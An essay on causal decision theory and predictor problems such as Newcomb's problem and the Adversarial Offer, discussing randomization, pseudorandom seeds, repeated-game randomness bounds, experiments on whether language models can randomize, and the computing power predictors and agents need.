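In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed argued against CDT by adding a merchant to the story of the man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. For a small fee, the merchant offers to toss a fair coin for him. Death, who is very good at predicting people, can foresee whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land.

Lu's undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation. Let survival be worth 10 units, the fee be Δ and the probability that Death is in Damascus be e. CDT values going to Aleppo at 10e, staying in Damascus at 10(1 − e) and paying for the coin at 5 − Δ. The first two values sum to 10, so at least one is always 5 or more. CDT therefore refuses the coin at any price above zero, even though people who use the coin survive half the time and people who choose a city themselves almost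 always die. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

The same happens in the Adversarial Offer if the buyer has to rent the coin for 10 cents. He expects to gain 40 cents by using the coin and at least 50 cents by choosing the better box, so he turns the coin down. He then loses 25 cents on average, when he could have gained 40 with the coin.

Lu accepts the calculation but denies that it counts against CDT. He describes a causal agent who at first leans towards one city, realizes that Death is probably there, leans a little more towards the other, and keeps adjusting. The process settles when the agent is equally likely to go to either city and has no inclination to pay for the coin. Following the philosopher William Harper, Lu suggests that this agent has turned himself into a random device, so he has no reason to buy one. Lu then asks how Death could have predicted a choice that the agent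 himself couldn't foresee. He argues that even a perfect simulation of the agent's reasoning would only show that the agent is equally likely to choose either city.

The last step is doubtful, because a choice can seem random to the person who makes it and still be predictable to others. Neal gives the example of someone who decides according to whether the digits of his phone number add up to an even number. He probably doesn't know the answer until he works it out, so to him it is as good as a coin toss. But anybody who has his number and knows his method can do the same sum. Lu's reply therefore works only if Death cannot predict some part of the agent's final choice, and Ahmed can stipulate that Death can predict everything except the merchant's coin.

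### Does causal deliberation amount to randomizing?

Neal's August 2026 paper gives a more detailed argument about Newcomb insurance, a two-stage problem that Ahmed invented. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the participant would take one box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or two, the participant must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is known to be more than 75% accurate.

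A causal reasoner who plans both stages together has two sensible plans, both ending with a bet that the forecast was wrong. If he takes one box, he gets $75 in total whatever the forecast was. If he takes two, he gets $175 if the predictor expected one and loses $25 if the predictor expected two, so taking two is better if he thinks a forecast of one box is more likely than not. But once he leans towards taking two boxes, he has reason to think the predictor expected this, and taking one looks better. When he leans towards one box, taking two looks better again.

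Neal imagines that the participant has no coin and must choose using a screen that shows "1" or "2". Pressing a button switches the number, and whatever is on the screen when a hidden timer runs out is his final choice. The causal reasoner presses the button whenever the other number looks better, so he keeps switching back and forth. Neal calculates that the screen will show each number about half the time. The participant doesn't know when the timer will stop, so from his point of view his choice is random. If the transparent box held $40 and the predictor were 80% accurate, he would instead take one box about a sixth of the time.

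The participant never decided to randomize and was only following CDT as well as he could. Neal concludes that forbidding randomization in this problem is unreasonable, because it would forbid one of the decision methods that the problem is supposed to test. He also argues that the problem cannot be set up with ordinary methods of prediction. Exactly when a person presses the button depends on things like stray thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. To be right even 80% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail.

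The argument can be extended to the Adversarial Offer. If the screen showed "B1" or "B2", the buyer would keep pressing the button and end up with each box half the time. Like Schwarz's undecided buyer, he would profit as long as the seller could not predict his final choice. He also couldn't reasonably believe that she was 75% accurate about buyers like him, so the offer as described would be impossible.

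This is a good defence of a causal buyer who keeps reconsidering, but orthodox CDT doesn't require him to reconsider. A buyer who compares the two boxes once, with a fixed rule for ties, never touches the button again. Forbidding randomization therefore rules out the buyer Neal describes but not the one Oesterheld and Conitzer criticise.

Neal's argument also depends on his participants being people. A deterministic program could follow the same procedure, switching between B1 and B2 thousands of times until it reached a set number of steps. It might be unable to know the result without carrying out the steps, so its final choice could seem random to it. But however long it deliberated, a seller with an exact copy could run the copy to the end and see which box it chose.

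Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person accurately enough in a case like this, since the switching could magnify even the smallest error in the simulation. This is a serious difficulty in simulating a brain, but a digital copy that gets exactly the same inputs doesn't introduce such errors. The program can escape prediction if when it stops depends on something the copy doesn't share, such as a physical source of noise or the arrival time of a network message. This gives it a real coin to flip, so separate runs will sometimes give different answers, and a seller who notices this can leave both boxes empty.

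## Can a program's random choices be reproduced?

When a program needs a random choice, it usually computes one from a starting number, and anyone who repeats the calculation from the same number gets the same result. Randomizing protects a software buyer only if the seller cannot repeat the calculation, which depends on how the buyer's program generates its random numbers and how much of that process the seller can see.

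### Seeds, states and outputs

A pseudorandom generator is a program that produces random-looking numbers by calculation. It uses a starting number, called the seed, to set up an internal state that it keeps in memory. Each time it is asked for a number, it changes the state by a fixed rule and calculates an output from the new state. The same seed therefore always produces the same outputs in the same order.

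A tiny generator might have a whole number from 0 to 15 as its state. It updates the state by multiplying it by 5, adding 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 16. The buyer takes B1 if the new state is below 8 and B2 otherwise. With the seed 7, the states are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, so he buys B1, B1, B2, B2, B2, B1.

A seller who knows the rule but not the seed starts with 16 possible states. Eight of them fit the buyer's first purchase, five fit the first two, two fit the first three, and only one fits the first four. After the fourth purchase, she can predict every box he buys.

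Real generators have much larger states. The Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard random module uses, has a state of 19,937 bits. Its outputs look random in most statistical tests, but 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs reveal the whole state. A seller who sees only which of two boxes the buyer takes learns one bit per purchase, so she needs roughly 20,000 purchases. She needs far fewer if the program's seed is short or easy to guess. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to try on an ordinary computer, and about 32 purchases usually leave only one or two that fit. A seed taken from the time of day is even easier to find.

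Cryptographic generators are meant to prevent others from reproducing a program's random choices. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) gives the standard definition: a fast deterministic algorithm that stretches a short, truly random seed into a longer sequence that no fast program can tell from truly random bits. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to unpredictability, meaning that no fast program that has seen the outputs so far can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. The algorithm can be public as long as the seed stays secret. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern encryption depends on the same assumption.

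A hardware source of randomness measures something physical, such as electrical noise in a chip, and has no seed. Operating systems usually use hardware noise to seed a cryptographic generator.

| What the seller has | Ordinary generator | Cryptographic generator | Hardware noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | The probability of each choice, and the choices themselves if she can guess the seed | The same | The probability of each choice |
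| The code and enough past choices | Every later choice | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| The code and the seed | Every choice | Every choice | There is no seed |

The buyer's code shows the seller that the buyer flips coins, and that is enough for her to leave both boxes empty for buyers who do. Game theorists call this kind of prediction mixed-strategy simulation. If the prediction includes the result of the flip, they call it pure-strategy simulation.

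For pure-strategy simulation, the seller must know both the seed and how many random numbers the program has already used, since one extra draw for an unrelated purpose shifts every later choice. If she copies the program before it has taken a seed from hardware noise, her copy will take a different one. If she copies the whole machine while it is running, including the operating system's generator, the copy and the original will make the same choices until one of them adds fresh noise to its state. A buyer who adds fresh noise before each purchase makes an old copy useless for predicting his coin.

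### How many random bits does a player need?

A buyer who faces the offer repeatedly is in much the same position as someone playing matching pennies. With a prize just over $2, the seller gains about a dollar when she predicts his box correctly and loses about a dollar when she doesn't. The mathematics of repeated matching pennies therefore shows how much he loses if his program has too little randomness.

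If the players repeat the game for n rounds, the only equilibrium is for each to flip a fair coin every round, which uses n random bits per player. Budinich and Fortnow prove that, for any γ from 0 to 1, if one player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits, the other has a deterministic strategy with an expected average payoff of at least γ per round. Against such a strategy, a buyer with slightly less than one random bit for every two sales would lose at least 50 cents per sale on average.

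The winning strategy is the elimination that worked against the tiny generator. The seller lists every sequence of moves that the buyer's random bits could produce. In each round she forecasts the move that most of the remaining sequences make, and afterwards she crosses out the sequences that made the other move. Suppose a share p of them make the more common move. She then earns 2p − 1 on average in that round, and she learns

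H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about which sequence is the right one. These two quantities add up to at least 1 for every p from 1/2 to 1. When the sequences split evenly, she earns nothing but learns a whole bit. When they all agree, she learns nothing but earns a whole dollar, and at p = 0.8 she earns 60 cents and learns 0.72 bits. Since she has fewer than n(1 − γ) bits to learn over n rounds, she must earn at least nγ.

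A buyer whose program runs on a seed of b bits can lose at least n − b dollars over n sales. With a 32-bit seed and 1,000 sales, the loss can be at least $968.

In a γ-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than γ by switching strategies. Budinich and Fortnow also show that the n-round game has such an equilibrium exactly when each player has at least n(1 − γ) random coins, so the bound is tight.

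Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, had already proved a more general theorem, which covers any game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They measure randomness by entropy, the average uncertainty about a choice in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a coin that lands heads 89% of the time has an entropy of 0.5. Their theorem needs a few definitions:

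- U(x) is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee in a single round using a mix with entropy of at most x.
- cav U is the smallest concave function that is never below U.
- η(n) is the limit on the total entropy of his play over n rounds.
- W is the highest average payoff per round that he can guarantee within that limit.
- V is the value of a single round, and U(0) is what he can guarantee in it without randomizing.

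Then, for every n,

(cav U)(η(n)/n) − (V − U(0))/n ≤ W ≤ (cav U)(η(n)/n).

It follows that if η(n)/n approaches some number γ as n grows, W approaches (cav U)(γ).

In matching pennies V is 0, U(0) is −1 and (cav U)(x) is x − 1 for x up to 1. A player with half a bit of randomness per round can therefore keep his average loss down to about 50 cents per round, but no lower. If he tosses the 89% coin in every round, the seller predicts him correctly 89% of the time and takes 78 cents per sale. If he instead tosses a fair coin in half of the rounds and lets her predict him in the others, she is right 75% of the time and takes 50 cents. The formula uses cav U instead of U because he can save up randomness in this way.

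Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, show that a player with too little randomness can be exploited in repeated two-player zero-sum games. Let v be the value of the single-round game, and let β be the smallest entropy of any strategy with which the column player can hold the row player to v. If β > 0, then for every ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1 there is a constant c > 0 such that, when the column player's strategy over n rounds has entropy (1 − ε)βn, the row player has a deterministic strategy that earns at least v + c per round on average. In matching pennies β is 1 bit, and in ordinary rock-paper-scissors it is about 1.58 bits.

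The result doesn't hold for every game. If each player has some equilibrium that gives him a higher payoff than the others could force him down to, the repeated game has an equilibrium that uses a fixed total amount of randomness, however many rounds there are. The players can threaten to punish anyone who deviates, so they don't have to keep randomizing as they would in matching pennies. Such threats don't help a seller and a buyer who divide a fixed sum, because they have no better outcome to protect.

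### An opponent with limited computing power

The elimination strategy requires the seller to examine every possible seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so she cannot in practice win the $744 that she could in principle win from 1,000 sales. A further theorem by Budinich and Fortnow formalizes this limit on computation by requiring both players' strategies to run in time polynomial in n, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For every δ > 0, the game then has equilibria that use only n^δ random coins if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The equilibria are approximate, but for any k > 0 the most a player can gain by deviating is below n^(−k) once n is large enough.

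With δ = 1/2, for example, a million rounds would take about a thousand random bits instead of a million, though the theorem holds only for sufficiently large n. Under a further assumption about hard-to-compute functions, one player needs only a number of bits proportional to log n. This requires his opponent's running time to stay within a fixed power of n, though his own may be longer.

Hubáček and colleagues prove a matching negative result for other zero-sum games. They consider a game with value v, repeated for n rounds, in which no player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. They assume that almost one-way functions, which only need to be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, do not exist. Then for any efficient column-player strategy that uses o(n) random bits (so the bits per round tend to zero), the row player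 has a polynomial-time strategy with an expected average payoff of v + δ(n). For large n, δ(n) is at least n^(−c) for some constant c. Under this assumption, the repeated game therefore has no equilibrium between efficient players in which either uses so few bits.

This advantage can be very small. In the proof, the row player learns the other player's random bits and uses them to gain in one round. Averaged over the whole game, that gain is a constant divided by n per round. The paper leaves open whether an efficient opponent could always gain a constant amount per round.

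These theorems show that a short seed is enough for a buyer if the seller sees only his purchases and his generator is sound. They don't protect him if she can read the seed, because she then wins every round without having to learn anything.

### How a language model draws its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The temperature, T, controls how spread out the probabilities are. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the model gives "B1" a 60% chance and "B2" a 40% chance at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the chances become 69% and 31%, and at 2 they become 55% and 45%. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most likely token.

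A program's random choices normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so fixing the seed fixes them. But a language model can answer identical requests differently, even with the same seed or a temperature of zero, because the scores it gives to possible tokens may change slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

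Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the calculations. A user who sends the same request twice usually shares the server with different people each time. The researchers asked a large open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the reproducible version took 42 seconds and the standard version took 26.

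Developers have reasons to want reproducible answers, such as finding bugs and making training more stable. But reproducibility would also let a seller who had the buyer's weights, prompt and seed compute his exact reply. Without it, her copy might diverge from the buyer during a long chain of reasoning, and she would have to run it several times and count how often each answer came up.

However, rounding differences are a poor source of randomness. In the 1,000 runs, all the answers had the same first 102 tokens, and 992 had the same 103rd token. A buyer whose model strongly favours one box will almost always choose it, whatever the rounding does.

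### Can language models mix?

A seller needs the seed only if the model's choice varies between draws. Recent experiments suggest that it often doesn't, even when the model is told to randomize. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests for each probability. The models nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2% of the time when asked for 45%, and raising its temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

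Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found the same in newer models. He tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The task had nine target probabilities from 1% to 99%, and Foster varied the two actions' letter labels and their order in the prompt. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely action. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, where exact randomizing would have given about 166.

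The models were not much better at simulating the fair coin that a buyer of boxes needs. When Foster asked for an even chance, Luna chose the first-named action 84% of the time and Haiku 63%. Gemini's 51% is an average of 35% when the prompt listed that action first and 67% when it listed it second, so a seller who knew the order would forecast its choice correctly about two-thirds of the time.

When the models could see their earlier choices, they looked more balanced but were no harder to predict. Five of the six moved to between 49% and 55%, but they switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each action, when about 12 would by chance. A seller who always forecast a switch would be right at least 80% of the time against these models and could earn 60 cents or more per dollar. Yang and Zhang found a similar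 pattern when they asked for several answers in one reply. The second answer tended to compensate for the first, and the totals varied less than random answers would.

Foster also had the models play a one-shot version of matching pennies in which the row player wants to match and one of the row player's prizes is two, four or eight times the base amount. In equilibrium the row player still chooses each action half the time, because its mix has to keep the opponent from profiting and the opponent's prizes haven't changed. But when the larger prize was eight times the base amount, the models chose the action with that prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People in an earlier laboratory experiment had done so 96% of the time.

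Foster read a random sample of replies. In all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one, the model wrote "But since I have to pick one" after noting that it should be flipping a coin.

One reply from a model is a good predictor of another. When Foster compared separate replies to the same row-player prompt, they agreed at least 90% of the time for every model and prize except Gemini at four times the base prize, where they agreed 57% of the time. A seller who asked the model the same question once beforehand could usually predict its choice.

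### Giving the model a coin

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it in almost every decision. The average gap between the target and actual frequencies fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

The tool helped less in the game, where the models had to decide themselves whether to randomize and with what probabilities. To measure what an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt at random into two halves. He used one half to pick the opponent's best action and the other to test how much that action earned.

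| Model | Decisions using the tool when the prize was four or eight times the base | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

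The gains are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over all versions of the game. With the tool, the gains for Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 usually didn't use the tool when one prize was larger than the rest. Nemotron used it nearly every time but with the wrong probabilities. As the column player, it chose one action in 31% of replies, while the equilibrium probability was 12.5%.

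The opponent needed little data. Foster collected ten replies per prompt from the commercial models, so the opponent saw only five before choosing an action. It still gained 16% to 26% when the models had no tool. It saw 20 replies from each open-weight model. However, it was tested on the same prompt it had studied, and the models were not trying to outguess it. Foster leaves open whether the same habits persist in other settings and whether an opponent who adapts over time would learn to exploit them.

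Repeated play gives an opponent other patterns to exploit. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models played 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against each other and themselves. In 63 of 126 runs, a model's next move depended significantly on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 human players. Against a simple program that changed its move after a win and kept it after a loss, the models finished an average of 6.4 wins behind, while people finished 6.4 wins ahead.

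*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests whether models know when to randomize by supplying the random choices for them. The game is based on a Chinese story about the general Tian Ji, who won a horse race by choosing which horse to run against which. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and picks an unused one in each round, and the faster horse wins a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each move, the system privately suggests a random horse to each of five models, which can take the suggestion or ignore it.

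The weaker models, such as Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly followed fixed plans even when told in the prompt that random choice was the equilibrium. Stronger ones, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, took the random horse more often after this hint, but went back to deliberate choices against weaker opponents to exploit them. This can be sensible against a predictable opponent, but it makes the model predictable too. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments, so comparisons between individual models are rough.

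Foster recommends giving a model both the random device and the probabilities to use, where the right probabilities are known. An owner who does this also has to protect the device. In the task with stated probabilities, the commercial models used the same simple rule to turn the random number into an action in at least 1,066 of 1,080 decisions, so a seller who knew the number would nearly always know the choice.

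The numbers in Foster's experiment were pseudorandom. His program computed each one from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the position of the draw, so he could replay every draw later. This is good practice in research because it lets other people check the results. The master seeds, such as 2026101701, look like a date followed by a two-digit serial number. If a buyer's tool chose its seeds in the same way, a seller who knew the method would have only 36,500 seeds to try for a whole year, and about 20 observed coin flips would usually be enough to find the right one.

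## How much computing power does the predictor need, and what if the agent has more?

A seller needs very little computing power to profit from the Adversarial Offer, as long as the buyer doesn't work out her forecast. A buyer with her method, her data and enough time can repeat her calculation and take the full box every time.

### Forecasting by category

The simplest predictor that Neal describes sorts people into categories and looks at what others in each category have done before. One of his examples for Newcomb's problem has three categories, and the same figures could describe buyers of boxes. Suppose a fifth of buyers belong to a group in which 80% take B1, three-tenths to a group in which 10% do, and half to a group in which 70% do. If the seller always forecasts the more common choice in the buyer's group, her accuracy is

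0.2 × 80% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 78%.

With a prize of $2.25, the seller earns about 50 cents per sale. She only has to look up one of three numbers, and she doesn't need to know why the groups differ.

Narrower categories usually give better forecasts. Neal combines four yes-or-no facts about a person, including whether they were born in North America and whether they have taken a philosophy course, to get 16 categories. Twenty such facts would give more than a million, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to learn how people in each category choose. Neal suggests using a statistical model that assumes the facts and the choice are related only in pairs. This model has 231 parameters, and forecasting one person's choice takes about twenty additions. Because the assumption is probably only roughly true, he would then group people by the model's forecasts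 and count how a new sample of people from each group chose.

Most of the effort goes into collecting the data. To get realistic choices from the first participants, Neal's predictor has to deceive them, perhaps by bribing people to say that they have already taken part and were predicted correctly.

This method works less well for people whose choices depend on small accidents. Neal mentions participants who might decide differently if a memory happened to surface or a pencil broke during a calculation. Predicting such accidents would require a full simulation of both the person and the room.

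### The cost of a full simulation

Simulating a program step by step takes at least as much work as running it, and usually more, because the simulator also has to keep track of the program's state. If the buyer deliberates for ten billion steps, his copy must also run for ten billion steps.

Predicting a particular buyer can still take much less computation than simulating him. If he deliberates for a million steps and then always takes B1, a seller who has noticed this can predict his choice without any calculation. A seller may also be able to predict a language model's decision from its internal activations before the model makes it. But no shortcut works for every program. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that there are problems a computer can solve in a given time but not in a much shorter one.

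Neal's predictor has to run the simulation faster than real life, because it must fill the boxes before the participant starts to deliberate. The seller in the Adversarial Offer has more time, since she makes her forecast the day before. A day is 8,640 times as long as ten seconds, so if the buyer deliberates for ten seconds, her computer could be thousands of times slower than his. Extra machines would let her simulate many buyers at once, but they wouldn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

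A perfect copy of the buyer lets the seller predict his choice with 100% accuracy, so by the break-even formula for two boxes, simulation is profitable whenever it costs less than the price of a box. This gives the buyer a reason to make himself expensive to simulate.

### A buyer who can compute the forecast

Suppose the buyer knows the seller's method and has time to run it. If he finds that she predicted B1, he knows the $3 is in B2, so he buys B2 and gains $2. He can do this in every sale, so she never predicts his purchases correctly. CDT and EDT both recommend this, because he already knows where the money is. With a $3 prize, a seller who predicts everyone else perfectly still loses money if more than a third of her buyers can do this.

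*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a similar game to show that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness in how it makes decisions. A predictor with the agent's source code puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. Casper says that a CDT agent would keep playing this "impossible-to-win game" and lose every round. But the game is impossible to win only if the predictor also has time to run the agent's code and the agent can't run the predictor's. A CDT agent with enough computing power to run the predictor's code would win $3 a round without changing its decision theory.

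Forecasts based on categories are the easiest for the agent to repeat, as in the story of the oracle who asks only about philosophy. Neal points out that a predictor can prevent this by using facts that people don't know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants.

A buyer who doesn't know how people in his category tend to choose can still learn something useful from the category's size. Neal considers a predictor that is right 70% of the time overall and a population split into two categories, one with 80% of the people. A participant who starts with no opinion about how either category chooses should think the predictor is right about him with probability 0.72 if he is in the larger category and 0.63 if he is in the smaller one. In the Adversarial Offer with a $3 prize, an EDT buyer from the larger category therefore values a box at about $0.85 and declines, while one from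 the smaller category values it at about $1.11 and buys.

Like the buyer, the seller can protect herself by randomizing, because the buyer can't compute a forecast she chooses by a private coin toss. With a $2.25 prize, she then loses 12.5 cents per sale on average, compared with $1.25 if he knows which box is full. But she also gives up her profit from the buyers she could have predicted.

### Can anyone predict an agent that does the opposite?

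The buyer's trick leads to a general argument that no predictor can be right about every agent. Suppose a program P is meant to forecast the choice of any other program. Now write a program A that runs P on A's own code and takes whichever box, B1 or B2, P did not forecast. Any answer P gives about A is then wrong. If P tried to avoid this by simulating A, the simulated A would run P, which would start another simulation of A, and so on, so P would never answer. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

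Just seeing what is in the boxes can have the same effect. Neal considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A participant who takes one box when the larger sum is missing, and both when it is there, makes any forecast wrong, while one who does the reverse makes any forecast right.

The philosopher Michael Scriven applied this reasoning to people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined someone who wants above all to avoid being predicted, and a predictor who has all the relevant facts, the laws of human behaviour and enough calculating ability. The person could have the same facts, laws and ability, so they could work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if they are fully determined.

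David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes both people have enough time to finish. The predictor has to work out the other person's calculations, so the more he calculates, the longer she needs. He is trying to duplicate her prediction, so he also needs longer the more she calculates. Each may be able to have enough time for any fixed amount of calculation by the other, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough at once. If she has time to take his whole calculation into account, he doesn't have time to duplicate her prediction, and vice versa.

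### Whoever has more time

This can be restated as a contest between two time budgets. Suppose it takes three steps to simulate one step of another program, and the buyer and seller know each other's code. The result depends on how many steps each can run:

| Seller's budget | Buyer's budget | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million steps | 1 million steps | She simulates him to the end in 3 million steps, and the box he buys is empty |
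| 1 million steps | 10 million steps | He runs her method to the end in 3 million steps and buys the full box |
| 1 million steps | 1 million steps | Neither can finish simulating the other, and she has to rely on statistics |

Each side would therefore like to set its computing budget after seeing the other's. If the seller has 10 million steps, the buyer wants a little over 30 million, and if the buyer has that many, the seller wants more than 90 million.

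The buyer has an advantage in the Adversarial Offer because the seller has to finish her forecast before she fills the boxes, while he can keep calculating afterwards. If his program runs until it has worked out her forecast, her copy of it will do the same and won't finish within her computing budget.

She can respond by setting a deadline. Neal considers ample time to think after the boxes are filled an essential part of Newcomb's problem. He calls it ridiculous to allow a person less than half a second, as a proposal to predict choices from brain activity would do. But a computer can carry out billions of steps in half a second, so a seller could reasonably give a software buyer much less. A deadline of five milliseconds limits how much he can compute, while she can still take a day to make her forecast. He can refuse to trade on those terms, but an orthodox causal buyer who can't work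 out the forecast in time still expects one of the boxes to be worth more than its price.

### How much larger must the seller's machine be?

If the buyer and seller meet repeatedly, the seller can learn about the buyer from his earlier purchases. Game theorists have studied how much more powerful her machine must be than his to exploit this. They often represent the players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. For example, a machine with two states could buy B1 until the seller first forecasts B1, then buy B2 forever.

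Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed endlessly repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player may choose at random among all automata of a given size. Let the smaller player's machine have n states and the larger player's Q(n). If

ln Q(n) / n → 0

as n grows, the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, which in matching pennies is zero. A machine with n² or even n¹⁰ states therefore has almost no advantage over one with n states when n is large.

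The smaller machine can protect itself by choosing a random sequence of n moves and repeating it forever. At the start of each repetition, the larger machine is in one of its Q(n) states, and from any given state its forecasts for the next n moves are no better than guesses. Suppose the smaller machine has 1,000 states and the larger has a million. The chance that a given starting state leads to at least 600 correct forecasts out of 1,000 is less than one in a billion, so the chance that any of the million does is less than one in a thousand.

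An automaton with far more states than its opponent can win almost every round. Ben-Porath describes one that watches its opponent's moves until it can tell which automaton it is facing, then plays the best reply. The rounds it loses at first don't matter, since the game never ends. If its opponents have n states, it needs up to n states for each possible opponent. In matching pennies there are 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ automata with n states, so it could need about 10²⁴ states to beat every ten-state automaton.

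Later work greatly reduced this number. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that a machine whose number of states is 2ⁿ times some fixed power of n can beat every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds, and that no machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ states can do so. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) finds the same threshold for predicting nearly every move of a player who chooses his automaton at random. The advantage grows gradually with size, and a machine with 1.999ⁿ states already wins almost every round. When each side has ten moves, as in a ten-box offer, the threshold is about 10ⁿ.

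These numbers are less prohibitive than they sound, because they count states, and a machine with 2ⁿ states needs only n bits of memory. A buyer with 1,000 states uses about ten bits, and a seller could store what she needs to know about him in little more than 1,000 bits, or about 125 bytes. If he has 40 bits of memory, and so about 1.1 trillion states, she needs about 137 gigabytes. With 80 bits he is safe from any realistic seller by this measure. But to use that many states well, he would need a random list of moves far too long to store, so a real program would have to generate the list from a short seed.

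The seller also needs enough sales to learn from. According to Neyman and Spencer, a player with unlimited memory can predict almost every move of an n-state machine if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n, which is about 10,000 for a machine with 1,000 states. They mention a conjecture that the advantage disappears if it grows more slowly. Ben-Porath notes that his measure doesn't cover the work of choosing a strategy, so a seller with enough memory might still need a long time to work out what her records imply.

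All this assumes that the seller has to discover the buyer's automaton by playing against it. If she can read it, a machine with n states, the same number as his, is enough to track his state and play the best reply to it. Against a buyer with 40 bits of memory, reading his program reduces the memory she needs from 137 gigabytes to about 40 bits, not counting the space for the program.

### When extra power hurts the agent

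In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer gains if he can compute the forecast, but in Newcomb's problem the same ability can cost an agent the million. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have discussed this version of Newcomb's problem since 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor".

The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent but understands how the agent makes decisions. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor, so it can find out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes gives it an extra $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out without simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly computes that the box is empty and gets $1,000. An agent that could not compute the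 prediction might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this precise with agents that search for mathematical proofs. It uses two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard theory of sets. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA never proves anything false. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then for $1,000, and makes the first choice for which it finds one.

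In the version that goes badly, the agent can search through all proofs in PA, while the predictor can check only ZFC proofs up to a certain length. This lets the agent follow the predictor's whole calculation. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000, and if the box is empty, it proves that taking both gives $1,000. Either way, it takes both. The predictor finds a short ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the box empty.

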